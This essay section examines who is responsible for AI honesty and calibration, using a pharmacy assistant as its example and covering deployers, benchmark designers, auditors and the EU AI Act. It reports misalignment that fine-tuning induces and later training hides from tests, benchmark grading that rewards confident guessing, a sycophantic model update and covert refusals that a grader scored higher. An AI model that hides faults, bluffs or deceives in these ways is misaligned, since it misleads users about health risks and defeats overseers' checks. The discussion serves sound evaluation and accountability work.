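A pharmacy chain might train its assistant on old chat logs that contain some bad advice. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad medical advice and similar material produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. According to *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), bad examples can make a model dishonest even if they are only 1% of an otherwise ordinary training set. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score on MASK, a test of honesty under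 pressure, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Most of these experiments used artificial examples, so real business data may be less dangerous than they suggest. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on data written by humans caused broad misalignment only if the model became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. It also found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

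However, the problem may only have become harder to find. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless examples hid the misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training data. If a chain had fine-tuned its assistant on bad answers about medicines, its customers' questions about medicines would be the prompts most likely to bring out the fault.

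### The same model with different questions

A deployer can end up with a badly calibrated system without changing anything at all. Suppose a model says it is "80% sure" of every answer, and is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, it is right 80% of the time and perfectly calibrated. Now a pharmacy chain adopts the model, and its customers ask only hard questions because they find the easy answers on the packet. The same model is now overconfident by 15 percentage points. If *h* is the share of hard questions, then:

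$$\text{overconfidence} = 0.80 - \big[0.95(1-h) + 0.65h\big] = 0.30h - 0.15$$

The result is zero only when *h* is one half. If a shop's customers ask only easy questions, its assistant is instead underconfident by 15 points.

The developer could have trained the model to say "95% sure" on easy questions and "65% sure" on hard ones, which would keep it calibrated for any mixture of the two. But among the hard questions, the model might be right on 80% of those about common drugs and only 50% of those about rare ones, so a specialist clinic that asked about rare drugs would again have an overconfident assistant. The developer could divide the questions further, but as long as the model is sometimes unsure and sometimes wrong, its confidence will be off for some population. In the extreme case, that population is all the questions it answers wrongly while saying "65% sure".

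No developer can guarantee that an assistant will be well calibrated for every use, because calibration depends partly on who is asking, and the developer doesn't choose the deployer's customers. Better training still helps, because no business has customers who ask only the questions its assistant gets wrong.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions. The models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones. About three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think", so their wording gave little warning. The gap in error rates may be larger than a typical business would see, because more than half of the specialist questions came from a test built around common misconceptions.

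AI agents can also do worse in a new setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

### What a deployer may tell a model to do

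Developers set some limits on what deployers can instruct a model to do. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lets a business give Claude another name and personality, restrict it to certain tasks and have it withhold some information, but not make it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks or deceive users in ways that harm them. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. The constitution's definition of honesty includes calibration.

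The line between a persona and a deception is fairly clear at the extremes. If the chain calls its assistant "Penny" and makes it cheerful, it doesn't mislead customers about anything that matters to them. At the other extreme, *Disclosure By Design* (2026) gives the example of an instruction telling a model that it is a woman called Jane and must never admit to being an AI.

The chain's instruction to sound confident is harder to classify, because it can look like a choice about the assistant's personality. A confident tone does no harm when the assistant is sure that the shop closes at six, but when it is unsure about a drug combination, the same tone misleads the customer about how far she can rely on the answer. The instruction would be acceptable if it covered only manner, such as using short sentences and avoiding needless apologies, and if the chain also told the assistant to state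 any doubts about medicines.

Withholding information can also mislead customers. The chain can reasonably stop its assistant from discussing suppliers' prices, or even medicines in general, as long as the assistant says that it can't help with them. But suppose a customer asks about a painkiller, and the assistant recommends taking it with food and leaves out the risk for people on blood thinners because the chain told it not to alarm anyone. Everything the assistant said is true, but the customer will reasonably assume from the omission that there is no danger.

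Written limits may fail in practice, since Diep's results suggest that a professional role can override a model's usual openness. The limits also don't settle what the chain owes its customers. If the laboratory's model obeys an instruction it should have refused, the laboratory has failed in its duty, but the chain still shouldn't have given the instruction.

### Testing and preserving

Only the chain knows both its instructions and its customers' questions, so it should test the assistant on those questions with those instructions in place. This is less work than it sounds. If the assistant's true accuracy on drug questions is 65%, the standard error of a test with 100 questions is:

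$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{100}} \approx 0.048$$

A test of 100 questions will usually measure accuracy to within about ten points, which is enough to notice if answers the model calls "80% sure" are right only 65% of the time. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to mark each answer, the test takes five hours. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. The pharmacy chain should repeat the test whenever it changes the instructions or the laboratory changes the model. If the chain has fine-tuned its model, it should include questions close to the training examples, where hidden faults are most likely to appear.

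The chain can also use the results to correct the assistant. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) notes that calibration can come from outside a model, through adjustments based on questions set aside for this. This correction works only until the questions change again.

A second duty is not to make the system less honest or less well calibrated than it would otherwise be. If the laboratory has trained its model to express doubt, the chain shouldn't instruct it to hide that doubt or remove the stated confidence from the screen. Some changes to the developer's settings are acceptable, however. The shop with only easy questions has an underconfident assistant, and raising its stated confidence from 80% to 95% would make it better calibrated. A chain that wants to change something should be able to show, with a test before and after, that the change hasn't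 made the system less honest or less well calibrated.

A deployer's responsibility also covers side effects. A chain that fine-tunes its assistant to be friendly doesn't intend to make it agree with customers' mistakes, but after the experiments with warm models, it can hardly call that result unforeseeable.

### Reporting faults and telling customers

When the assistant fails, the chain should tell the laboratory. The laboratory may be able to read the conversation in which the assistant approved the painkiller, but it cannot know that the customer ended up in hospital, whereas the chain may know because she came back to complain. If fifty chains use the same model, a report from one can protect the customers of the others.

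A useful report includes the instructions the chain was using, since otherwise the laboratory can't tell whether the model or the instructions caused the fault. Reluctance to reveal instructions that make the chain look bad is not a good reason to send nothing, and neither is the need to remove customers' names and other identifying details from conversations about their health. The laboratory can make reporting easier by promising not to publish the instructions, and it has a duty in turn to read the reports and tell other deployers about serious faults.

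The chain also has to tell customers about the assistant's limits, but a general notice may have little effect. Diep cites a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues in which users trusted a chatbot more when it had an authoritative style, and telling them beforehand that it might be inaccurate did not reduce their trust. One experiment doesn't show that all warnings fail, but it is a reason to put the warning next to the answers it concerns and to make it specific, for example by saying that the assistant gets about one in three questions about drug combinations wrong. At that error rate, though, sending the customer to a pharmacist would be better than showing her the answer with a warning.

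The screen can prevent some errors. Sadi and colleagues also asked their questions with a key detail missing, such as the name of the person the question was about. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong in 52.0% of cases, compared with 39.1% when the question was complete. Similarly, a customer who asks whether she can take a painkiller may not think to mention her blood thinners. The chain could have the website ask which medicines she takes before the assistant answers.

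### A pharmacy with no engineers

These duties seem reasonable for a pharmacy chain with a technical department, but a family that owns one pharmacy and rents an AI assistant over the internet is less able to meet them.

A business that rents a model can't apply some remedies for misalignment, even if it hires an expert, because it has no access to the model's inner workings. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero by altering the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, while editing the finished model's weights did not fix the problem.

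Other remedies need less access. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that seemed to come from a user. Software can present the model's answer as if a user had written it, then ask the model how likely that answer is to be right. This improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. *REHEARSE* (2025) proposes having the model play a game in which it answers questions and receives scores for its stated confidence, then adding a summary of its record to later prompts. This requires no fine-tuning or access to the model's internals. But someone still has to know about these methods, set them up and check that they work on questions about medicines.

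The family can carry out a modest version of most of the duties. Its pharmacist can mark a hundred answers, report mistakes by email and put up a specific warning. It can leave the developer's settings alone, which is usually the safest choice for a firm without expertise. If it can't find the time to test the assistant on drug questions, it can limit the assistant to questions about opening hours and stock. Lack of skill excuses the family for not repairing the model, but not for offering untested advice about medicines. In Hopkins and colleagues' terms, the family can provide recourse by stopping the harm, while repair depends on the laboratory.

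The laboratory owes a small pharmacy more than it owes a large chain. It should supply tested instructions that the pharmacy can use unchanged without investigating their effects. It should keep medical answers off until a business switches them on, and explain at that point what it has tested and what the pharmacy still has to check. It should also announce changes to the model in advance and keep the old version available for a while, because an update can invalidate the pharmacist's five hours of marking.

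Much of the testing, like retraining, takes less work if one party does it for everyone. If a thousand independent pharmacies use the model and each spends five hours testing it, they spend 5,000 hours in total, mostly on the same questions. The laboratory could instead have pharmacists mark a thousand answers in 50 hours, then send the results to every pharmacy. A pharmacists' association could do the same if the laboratory gave it access. Each pharmacy would then need only a short check for whatever is unusual about its own customers.

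The laboratory might object that these services cost money and that small firms could choose another supplier. But Hopkins and colleagues point out that applications built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another, and that large business customers have far more influence over developers than small ones do. A chain with hundreds of shops can demand test results before signing a contract, while the family has to accept the standard terms. If those terms leave all the testing to a business that plainly can't do it, the laboratory has good reason to expect that nobody will test the assistant, and it should either do the testing itself or not offer the assistant to such businesses for questions about medicines.

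## What evaluators owe

The laboratory can retrain the assistant and the pharmacy chain can rewrite the assistant's instructions, but the test organisation can do neither. It might argue that, because it only writes questions and adds up scores, it isn't responsible for the faults it measures.

The laboratory trained its model partly to do well in the ranking, and the chain chose the model because of its rank. The test organisation therefore influences both what the laboratory builds and what the chain believes about it. It can't owe anybody an honest assistant, since it has no way to produce one, but it can owe them scoring that doesn't favour false confidence and reports that don't make a model look more reliable than it is. Similarly, a surveyor who inspects a house can't repair the roof, but she wrongs the buyer if she says the roof is sound without looking at it.

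Three kinds of evaluator have different amounts of influence. People who design benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) choose the questions and the scoring. Testers inside a company choose what to check before a release and report the results to their managers. Outside auditors examine a model or a company and vouch for their findings to people who can't check for themselves. An organisation can do more than one of these jobs. For example, OpenAI publishes SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and also tests its own models on it.

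### How grading favours guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, because any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above 0. On a question with four options, guessing at random earns a quarter of a point on average.

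The 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields). The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

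Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error alongside its main score. But in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that this number can't replace a count of false answers, because wrong answers marked "0% sure" don't increase it. They also note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which further rewards bluffing.

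### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model the rule in advance. Each question comes with a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

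Multiplying by (1 − *t*), which is positive, shows when this is better than the 0 points for abstaining:

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)t > 0 \iff p > t$$

So answering raises the expected score only if the model is more confident than the target. At a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's September 2025 version mistakenly prints 2, which would make it worth answering at any confidence above two thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.) Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, and Kalai and colleagues used this form in their experiment because it is easier to explain.

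Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. But some penalties are too small to discourage guessing much. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring in multiple-choice tests, includes a rule that subtracts 1/(*N* − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with *N* options. With four options, the penalty is a third of a point, which corresponds to a confidence target of only 25%. A random guess breaks even on average, so a model that can rule out even one option should guess.

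No target suits every use. Kalai and colleagues think stating the target in the instructions matters more than working out the right penalty for each case, which they don't attempt, because a capable model can adjust to a stated target even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. If the target is secret, some penalties will favor cautious models and others bold ones, and developers will argue about which is fair.

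### How the scoring changes a ranking

Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right. Model B answers 50, gets 45 right, and says "I don't know" to the rest. If both behave the same way whatever the target, their scores are:

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 60 | 45 |
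| 0.25 | 1/3 | 47 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 0 |

Right-or-wrong grading puts A ahead by 15 points, while a target of 0.75 puts B ahead by 90. They tie at a target of 0.3. If A gives the same answers as B to the 50 questions that B attempts, A's other 50 answers include 15 right and 35 wrong. Those answers are right 30% of the time, so giving them raises A's score only if the target is below 0.3. A pharmacy chain that looked only at the number of right answers would choose A, and its customers would get 40 wrong answers per hundred questions instead of five.

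Something similar happened with two OpenAI models that are now out of date. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. So o4-mini originally scored higher because it was more willing to guess, not because it knew more.

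The penalty alone doesn't identify a useful model. A program that says "I don't know" to everything scores 0 at every target, so in the example it would beat A at 0.75 and tie with B at 0.9. Benchmark designers should publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as well as the combined score. The chain can then apply whatever penalty fits its own customers.

### Are the tests really to blame?

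"Why Language Models Hallucinate" has four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI when it appeared in September 2025. It attributes hallucinations largely to how other people grade models, which is a convenient conclusion for a company whose models hallucinate. This doesn't undermine the proof, which anyone can check quickly. But the proof only shows which answers earn the most points, not that developers have to train their models to give those answers.

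Developers decide what to train for. They could ignore the leaderboards and use a reward that accounts for stated confidence, as the MIT experiment with Qwen did. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes using benchmark scores to choose which model to release from training a model on the benchmark's right-or-wrong rewards. Its example of the latter is reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where any reply without the matching number earns nothing. The choice to turn the test into a training method belongs to the developer and not to the designers of GSM8K, even if they could have guessed that somebody would make it.

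But developers compete for customers. Suppose two laboratories each have a model like A and could easily turn it into one like B. If customers buy whichever model has the most right answers, a laboratory that changes alone sees its score drop from 60 to 45 and loses business to its rival. If both change, neither falls behind and the public gets far fewer wrong answers, but each would still gain by switching back. If the models were scored with a target of 0.75 instead, the first laboratory to change would move ahead.

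Kalai and colleagues measured this effect on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their simple safeguard had each model answer a question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When the question stated no scoring rule, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 71% to 61%. When the question stated that abstaining earned half a point, the safeguard helped all four. On the equivalent scale, where a wrong answer loses one point and abstaining earns nothing, Gemini's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55. When the instructions were to always guess, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which is why the safeguard still helped slightly.

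This is good evidence that right-or-wrong grading makes models look less capable when they admit uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much that affects a company's decision about what to release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so developers can resist competitive pressure to raise accuracy scores. They also choose which scores to advertise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and any developer could publish one without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

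Competition therefore gives benchmark designers a duty, but developers still have theirs. The designers can change the incentive for every company at once, and changing a scoring rule costs far less than retraining a model. If they keep the current rule, the laboratory may face a harder decision, but it still knows that its model guesses about medicines.

### What has changed since

Kalai and colleagues wanted designers to change the established benchmarks, since separate hallucination tests rarely get as much attention, but most of the visible change has come from new tests. In the *Nature* version, nine of the same ten benchmarks still gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* describes the same fault in four widely used tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and HumanEval, a programming test.

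The most ambitious of the new tests is *AA-Omniscience*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ask each model 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health and law, and tell it that abstaining is better than being wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason for this scoring.

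The new scoring changed the order of the models. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36% accuracy, came first because it gave fewer wrong answers. When GPT-5 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct one, so its score was about −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. Newer models have since replaced these, and a new ranking doesn't mean companies have changed how they train, but the new scores give buyers information about wrong answers that accuracy alone doesn't.

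*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a stricter penalty of 4 points, equivalent to a target of 0.8, to commercial products that answer questions from a collection of documents. Unlike the tests that Kalai and colleagues recommend, it doesn't tell the products about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. This is closer to what customers experience, since a pharmacy customer wouldn't tell the assistant to answer only if it is at least 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are more realistic in this way. A pharmacy chain would want both kinds of test, to learn how cautious the assistant is by default and whether instructions could make it more cautious.

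### Do models follow the target?

Stating a target achieves little if models don't adjust to it. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models seem to do much worse. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. With a target of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a one-line instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher target made the models abstain slightly less. An evaluator who saw only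 the 91% figure might wrongly conclude that the models had become very careful.

Moon also checked whether individual decisions were consistent. A model that declines a question at a target of 0.5 shouldn't answer it at 0.9, unless its beliefs have changed. One model was inconsistent in this way on up to 40% of questions. In another experiment, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04, so poor estimates of their own accuracy were not the only problem.

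These were small models, and Moon, an independent researcher, fixed the main hypotheses before grading the answers but did not register them publicly. The results still give evaluators a good reason to publish more than an abstention rate. Moon recommends also reporting whether the model's decisions to answer or abstain change with the target, and which questions it answers. Software outside the model can enforce a target by comparing it with an estimate of the model's confidence, but when Moon adjusted the estimates using one set of trivia questions and applied the adjustment to another, the method did worse at a target of 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line.

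### Deciding what counts as "I don't know"

A scoring rule that gives credit for doubt depends on someone recognising doubt in the replies. Sadi and colleagues gave models questions with a key detail missing and had two people mark the replies. The two agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both marked for correctness, but they had made the same mistake. When a model asked which team or person the user meant, they often marked the reply as wrong, although their own rules counted it as an abstention. The researchers found the problem in a later check and changed 247 marks. They had already published figures based on the old marks, and they stated that the new figures replace them.

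Agreement between markers is not enough to show that a test measures what it should. In a pharmacy, asking "Which other medicines do you take?" is often the best reply, and a test that marks it as wrong would favour assistants that don't ask. Evaluators should check a sample of marks against the written rules before publishing, and correct the published results if they find a mistake later.

Scoring rules sometimes involve a judgment about what users need. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents know when not to act. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have held back, they did hold back but didn't say so. The benchmark counts this as a failure because a user who gets no explanation has nothing to act on. Full credit for these runs would have noticeably changed the ranking of the 17 models and raised Kimi K2.5's score by 24 percentage points, while half credit would have left the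 ranking almost the same. All three scoring choices are defensible, and the paper reports results for each, so readers who disagree with the benchmark's choice can use another.

The choice of grader can also create a conflict of interest. Jackson and colleagues used a Google model to mark answers from many companies' models, including Google's. They chose it because its marks agreed best with human marks, which is a good reason. But the ranking would be easier to trust if they also published how often another company's grader disagreed with Google's.

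### Testers inside the company

A laboratory's own testers have the best access to the model and can examine it before release, when faults are easiest to fix. They are also the least independent evaluators, because they work for people who want to release the model.

Evaluators' main duty is to tell the people who decide on a release what they found, in a form that is hard to ignore. The testers who had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update had only an impression to report. Testers with such an impression should turn it into a measurement, even a rough one. Counting how often the model agreed with the user in fifty conversations where the user states a mistaken belief might have been enough to delay the release.

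Testers should also choose their questions and pass mark before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop the drug questions as unrepresentative when the model does badly on them. If the laboratory publishes only its best results, testers who know about the others are partly responsible for misleading the public, though much less so than the managers who made the decision.

How much a company can expect of a single employee depends on how it treats bad news. A junior tester who reports a problem to her manager has probably done her part, even if the company releases the model anyway. The company owes her a way to reach someone who can stop the release without losing a bonus. If it has no such person, it can't blame the testers when nobody acts on their warning.

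### Who pays the auditor

Outside auditors exist because customers can't rely entirely on a company's account of itself. An audit is worth something only if the auditor would have reported a bad result. Suppose that one model in five is dangerously overconfident about medicines, and that an auditor passes 95% of the sound models. The value of a pass depends on how many of the dangerous ones also get through:

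| Share of dangerous models that pass | Chance that a model with a pass is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No audit | 20% |
| 40% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 19.1% |

A pass from the strict auditor halves the risk, but the pharmacy chain learns almost nothing from a pass by the lenient one. The two certificates may still look the same on a website.

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the laboratory chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year. Having the pharmacy chains pay would remove that reason, but each chain would prefer to let the others buy the report, and a family with one shop couldn't afford it. Laboratories could instead pay into a common fund, while somebody else chooses which auditor examines which model. They would still bear the cost, which seems fair since they earn money from the models, but they couldn't reward a favourable report with more work. The auditor should always disclose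 who pays it, any shares it owns and any other work it does for the laboratory.

### Access and embedded evaluators

An independent auditor with little access is not very useful either. An auditor who can only question the finished model can measure its accuracy and its stated confidence. But they can't see the training rewards, so they could not have discovered that one of OpenAI's grading tools scored covert refusals higher than open ones. They also can't tell whether the laboratory gave them the version that customers use, or whether it ran twenty tests and showed them the best five.

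In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could see a model while it is still in training and talk to the people who designed its rewards, which would solve much of the problem of access. But embedding them could also make independence harder, since an evaluator who shares an office with the engineers for a year may come to see things as they do, and may need the company's permission to publish. The pledges are voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

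The value of the pledges therefore depends on their terms. An embedded evaluator should be able to choose what to examine and publish its conclusions without the company's approval, except for details that would reveal real trade secrets or create security risks. The company shouldn't be able to dismiss the evaluator over an unfavorable report. The evaluation also has to cover honesty and calibration, because an evaluator whose contract covers only cyberattacks could spend a year at the company without learning that its model misleads people about medicines.

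### False assurance

A bad audit can be worse than none. The pharmacy chain might have had its own pharmacist check a hundred answers, but it may decide that this is unnecessary once it has a certificate. If the auditor carelessly missed a fault, the chain will then have skipped the test that would have found it.

Even a careful audit can miss a great deal. Suppose that 1% of the assistant's answers about medicines are dangerous. The probability that a test with 100 randomly chosen questions includes none of those answers is:

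$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If an assistant gives dangerous answers to 1% of questions about medicines, more than a third of audits that ask 100 questions would find none of them. An auditor would need to ask about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A retail chain whose customers ask the assistant 10,000 such questions each month would give them about 100 dangerous answers in that time. An auditor who finds no dangerous answers among 100 can honestly report that result, but shouldn't call the assistant safe.

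Auditors are responsible for what readers will reasonably conclude from their reports as well as for the literal wording. A report should state the model version, the date, the kinds of question asked and the instructions used, and it should name the obvious uses that the audit didn't cover. Müller and colleagues set a good example in their study of a questionnaire about how reliable chatbots seem to users. They list six things the study does not claim, including that the questionnaire can detect hallucinations and that its scores match any objective measure. A company could still quote the scores as proof that its chatbot is truthful, but only by ignoring that list. If a company misuses a report this way, the auditor should say so publicly, because the auditor's name makes the claim believable.

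When a certificate turns out to be wrong, the auditor's blame should depend on how it reached its conclusion. An auditor has done its duty if it used a sensible method and stated the method's limits. If it certified drug answers after testing only general knowledge, it has failed in that duty and shares responsibility for what happens to customers of any chain that relied on the certificate. The laboratory and the chain remain responsible too, because the laboratory may have known about faults that the auditor missed, and a chain that keeps receiving complaints can't answer them by pointing to a certificate.

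### Misconfigured tests

Responsibility is harder to settle when a test was set up wrongly. A 2026 dispute concerned whether the developer or its testing contractor was responsible for misconfigured tests. The same question can arise about honesty and calibration. Suppose the laboratory hires a contractor to test the pharmacy assistant, but the file it sends omits the chain's instruction to sound confident. The contractor tests the assistant without that instruction and reports that it is well calibrated. The laboratory passes the result on to the chain.

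Both companies could easily have prevented the mistake. The laboratory knew which instructions belonged in the file, and the contractor could have noticed that the assistant it was testing had none. Neither should be excused just because the other could have caught the error. If the contractor had asked for the full settings and the laboratory had assured it that they were complete, the laboratory would be mostly at fault. If the laboratory had sent the right file and the contractor had loaded the wrong one, the contractor would be mostly at fault.

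It helps to divide the work before the test starts. The laboratory can specify the settings in writing, the contractor can confirm which ones it used, and someone at the laboratory can read twenty of the recorded conversations before anyone relies on the result. These tasks deliberately overlap a little because a single check can fail. A contract can also determine which company pays if something goes wrong. But the customer on blood thinners never signed that contract, and the laboratory chose to hire the contractor and use its result, so the laboratory can't tell her that the contractor alone was responsible.

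## How the law divides the duties

The customer on blood thinners didn't sign any of the companies' contracts, so what she can demand from each of them depends on legislation and the courts. Few laws mention honesty or calibration in AI systems. The laws that come closest usually assign duties by role, for example to the company that made the system.

### A requirement and its bearer

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages, has the broadest rule on accuracy. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and maintain it throughout their life. It doesn't specify who must ensure this, but Article 16 makes the system's provider responsible for compliance.

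Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under their own name. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't mention stated confidence. A system that gives its confidence as 80% but is right 65% of the time could comply if 65% is appropriate for its purpose and the provider has declared it. A regulator might still object under Article 9, which requires providers to manage foreseeable risks to health.

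The appropriate level of accuracy is also still unclear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

The Act's rules that bear on honesty and calibration differ in form. "Existential" in this table means that a rule picks out a particular party for each system:

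| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Form | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Support their staff's understanding of AI | Universal (do one's part) | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform businesses that build on it | Existential | August 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | Provider of a system that talks to people | Ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI | Existential | August 2026 |
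| Articles 15 and 16 | Provider of a high-risk system | Ensure appropriate accuracy | Existential | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and report problems | Existential | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 25(4) | Provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers | Agree in writing what information and help the suppliers will give | Joint | December 2027 or August 2028 |

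The last rule is joint because neither company can make an agreement alone.

The Omnibus set later dates for the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex to the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. So as of December 2026, no company has a duty under Article 15 yet.

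A new rule that applies from 2 December 2026 divides a duty unusually clearly, although it doesn't concern honesty. It bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Providers may not market a system for this purpose, nor may they market one that foreseeably and reproducibly creates such material, unless it has reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to create the material, so a deployer that creates it by accident doesn't break the ban, even if the provider left out the safeguards. Each party is responsible for what it controls and can't excuse itself by blaming the other.

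### Becoming a provider

A business can become the provider of a high-risk system that another company made. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways this can happen: the business puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system.

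The original provider still has to help the new one. The amended text requires it to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. The new provider therefore becomes responsible for ensuring accuracy, but the original provider, which knows the most about the system's faults, must disclose them.

But the original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in the laboratory's terms of use may be enough under Article 25, though it is a weak moral excuse.

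The first of the three ways could surprise a small business. Suppose a family pharmacy rents an assistant that counts as high-risk and presents it to customers under the pharmacy's own name. The pharmacy may then have all the duties of a provider, including accuracy, even though it hasn't changed the system. Article 25 allows a contract to allocate the duties differently, so the family should ask for one.

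Separate rules cover businesses that modify a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission proposed that a business becomes the provider of a modified model if the computing power it uses for the modification is more than a third of what the original training took:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

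To reach the threshold, a business that simply trains the same model further would have to use about a third as much text as the original developer did, because computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of text. For a modern model, that means trillions of words. Five models became friendlier but less accurate after training on only 1,617 conversations, and GPT-4o became more deceptive after training on 6,000 short programming tasks. A pharmacy chain could make similar changes to its model and remain very far below the threshold.

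The Commission set the threshold so high because a low one would make thousands of small firms write technical documentation for models they had barely changed. But computing power is a very poor measure of how much a business has changed a model's honesty, which supports the view of Wang and colleagues that regulators should use technical proxies sparingly.

### The pharmacy under the AI Act

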